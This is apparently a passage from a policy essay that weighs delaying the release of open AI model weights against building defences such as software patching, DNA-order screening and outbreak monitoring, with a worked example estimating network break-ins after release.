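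The evidence on hacking supports much of this. Patching protects a computer against exploits that rely on the repaired flaw, including those written by foreign or stolen models, and no national release rule can do that. The essay's other main claim, that AI will change society only as fast as people and organisations can change, is harder to reconcile with Kapoor and colleagues' case for resilience. If so, organisations that take weeks to install a patch will also be slow to build resilience, while criminal groups have no purchasing departments or maintenance schedules to delay them.

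Resilience may fail in biology if Amodei is right that attackers would be much faster than defenders. In his July statement for Anthropic, he suggested that an attacker might need only widely available materials. He gave Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines, as an example of a defence that takes years.

That example only partly supports him. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and US regulators authorised the first vaccine 11 months later. Making and distributing billions of doses took much longer, and millions of people died in the meantime. Even 11 months is longer than the lag AISI measured between closed and open models, and that lag applies only to hacking. Nobody could use a six-month delay to develop a vaccine against a pathogen that doesn't exist yet.

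His argument is weaker against defences that are ready before an attack. Screening can stop an order on the day it arrives. Monitoring sewage can reveal an outbreak early. Good masks and cleaner indoor air protect people against many airborne diseases, even before anyone has identified the pathogen. These measures also take years to put in place, but governments can start now. If an attacker could get everything needed from widely available materials, screening would help much less, and more would depend on the other measures.

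No one has tested either position against a real AI-assisted biological attack. For hacking, there is at least data on how many flaws are found and how long they take to patch. In biology, the available figures measure how well suppliers screen orders, and even perfect screening results would not show how many attacks had been prevented.

### When a delay is worth having

Delaying a model's release and strengthening defences can help each other, because the delay gives defenders more time and their work makes the model less dangerous when it comes out. For hacking, a simple calculation shows how:

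break-ins after release = (vulnerable networks − networks repaired per month × months of delay) × share the model can break into

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 networks have the same security flaws and that a new open model would let criminals break into 5% of those still vulnerable when it is released. If the model is released immediately, they break into 50. If release is delayed by six months and operators repair 100 networks a month, 400 remain vulnerable and criminals break into 20. If nobody repairs anything during the delay, criminals still break into 50, but six months later.

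By the same calculation, if operators had repaired 600 of the networks before the developer finished training the model, break-ins would fall to 20. Researchers and businesses would not have to wait for the weights.

Delaying the release of a model's weights is mostly wasted if defenders can't use the model, or one like it, in the meantime. A developer that holds back its weights should give vetted defenders access on its own servers, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. In June, the American order against Mythos 5 at first cut off the partners who were using the model for defence.

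Defenders also lose time when findings wait in a queue. Anthropic already had far more possible flaws than people could check, so giving it another month to search would have achieved less than paying for more reviewers and maintainers. Longer delays would do little to protect a hospital scanner that will never receive an update, unless the hospital used the time to separate the scanner from the rest of its network.

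The most useful defences against biological attacks may take longer to build than any delay a single government can achieve. Officials who delay a model's release because of its biological abilities therefore need a task they can finish in that time, such as getting more DNA suppliers to install the repaired screening software.
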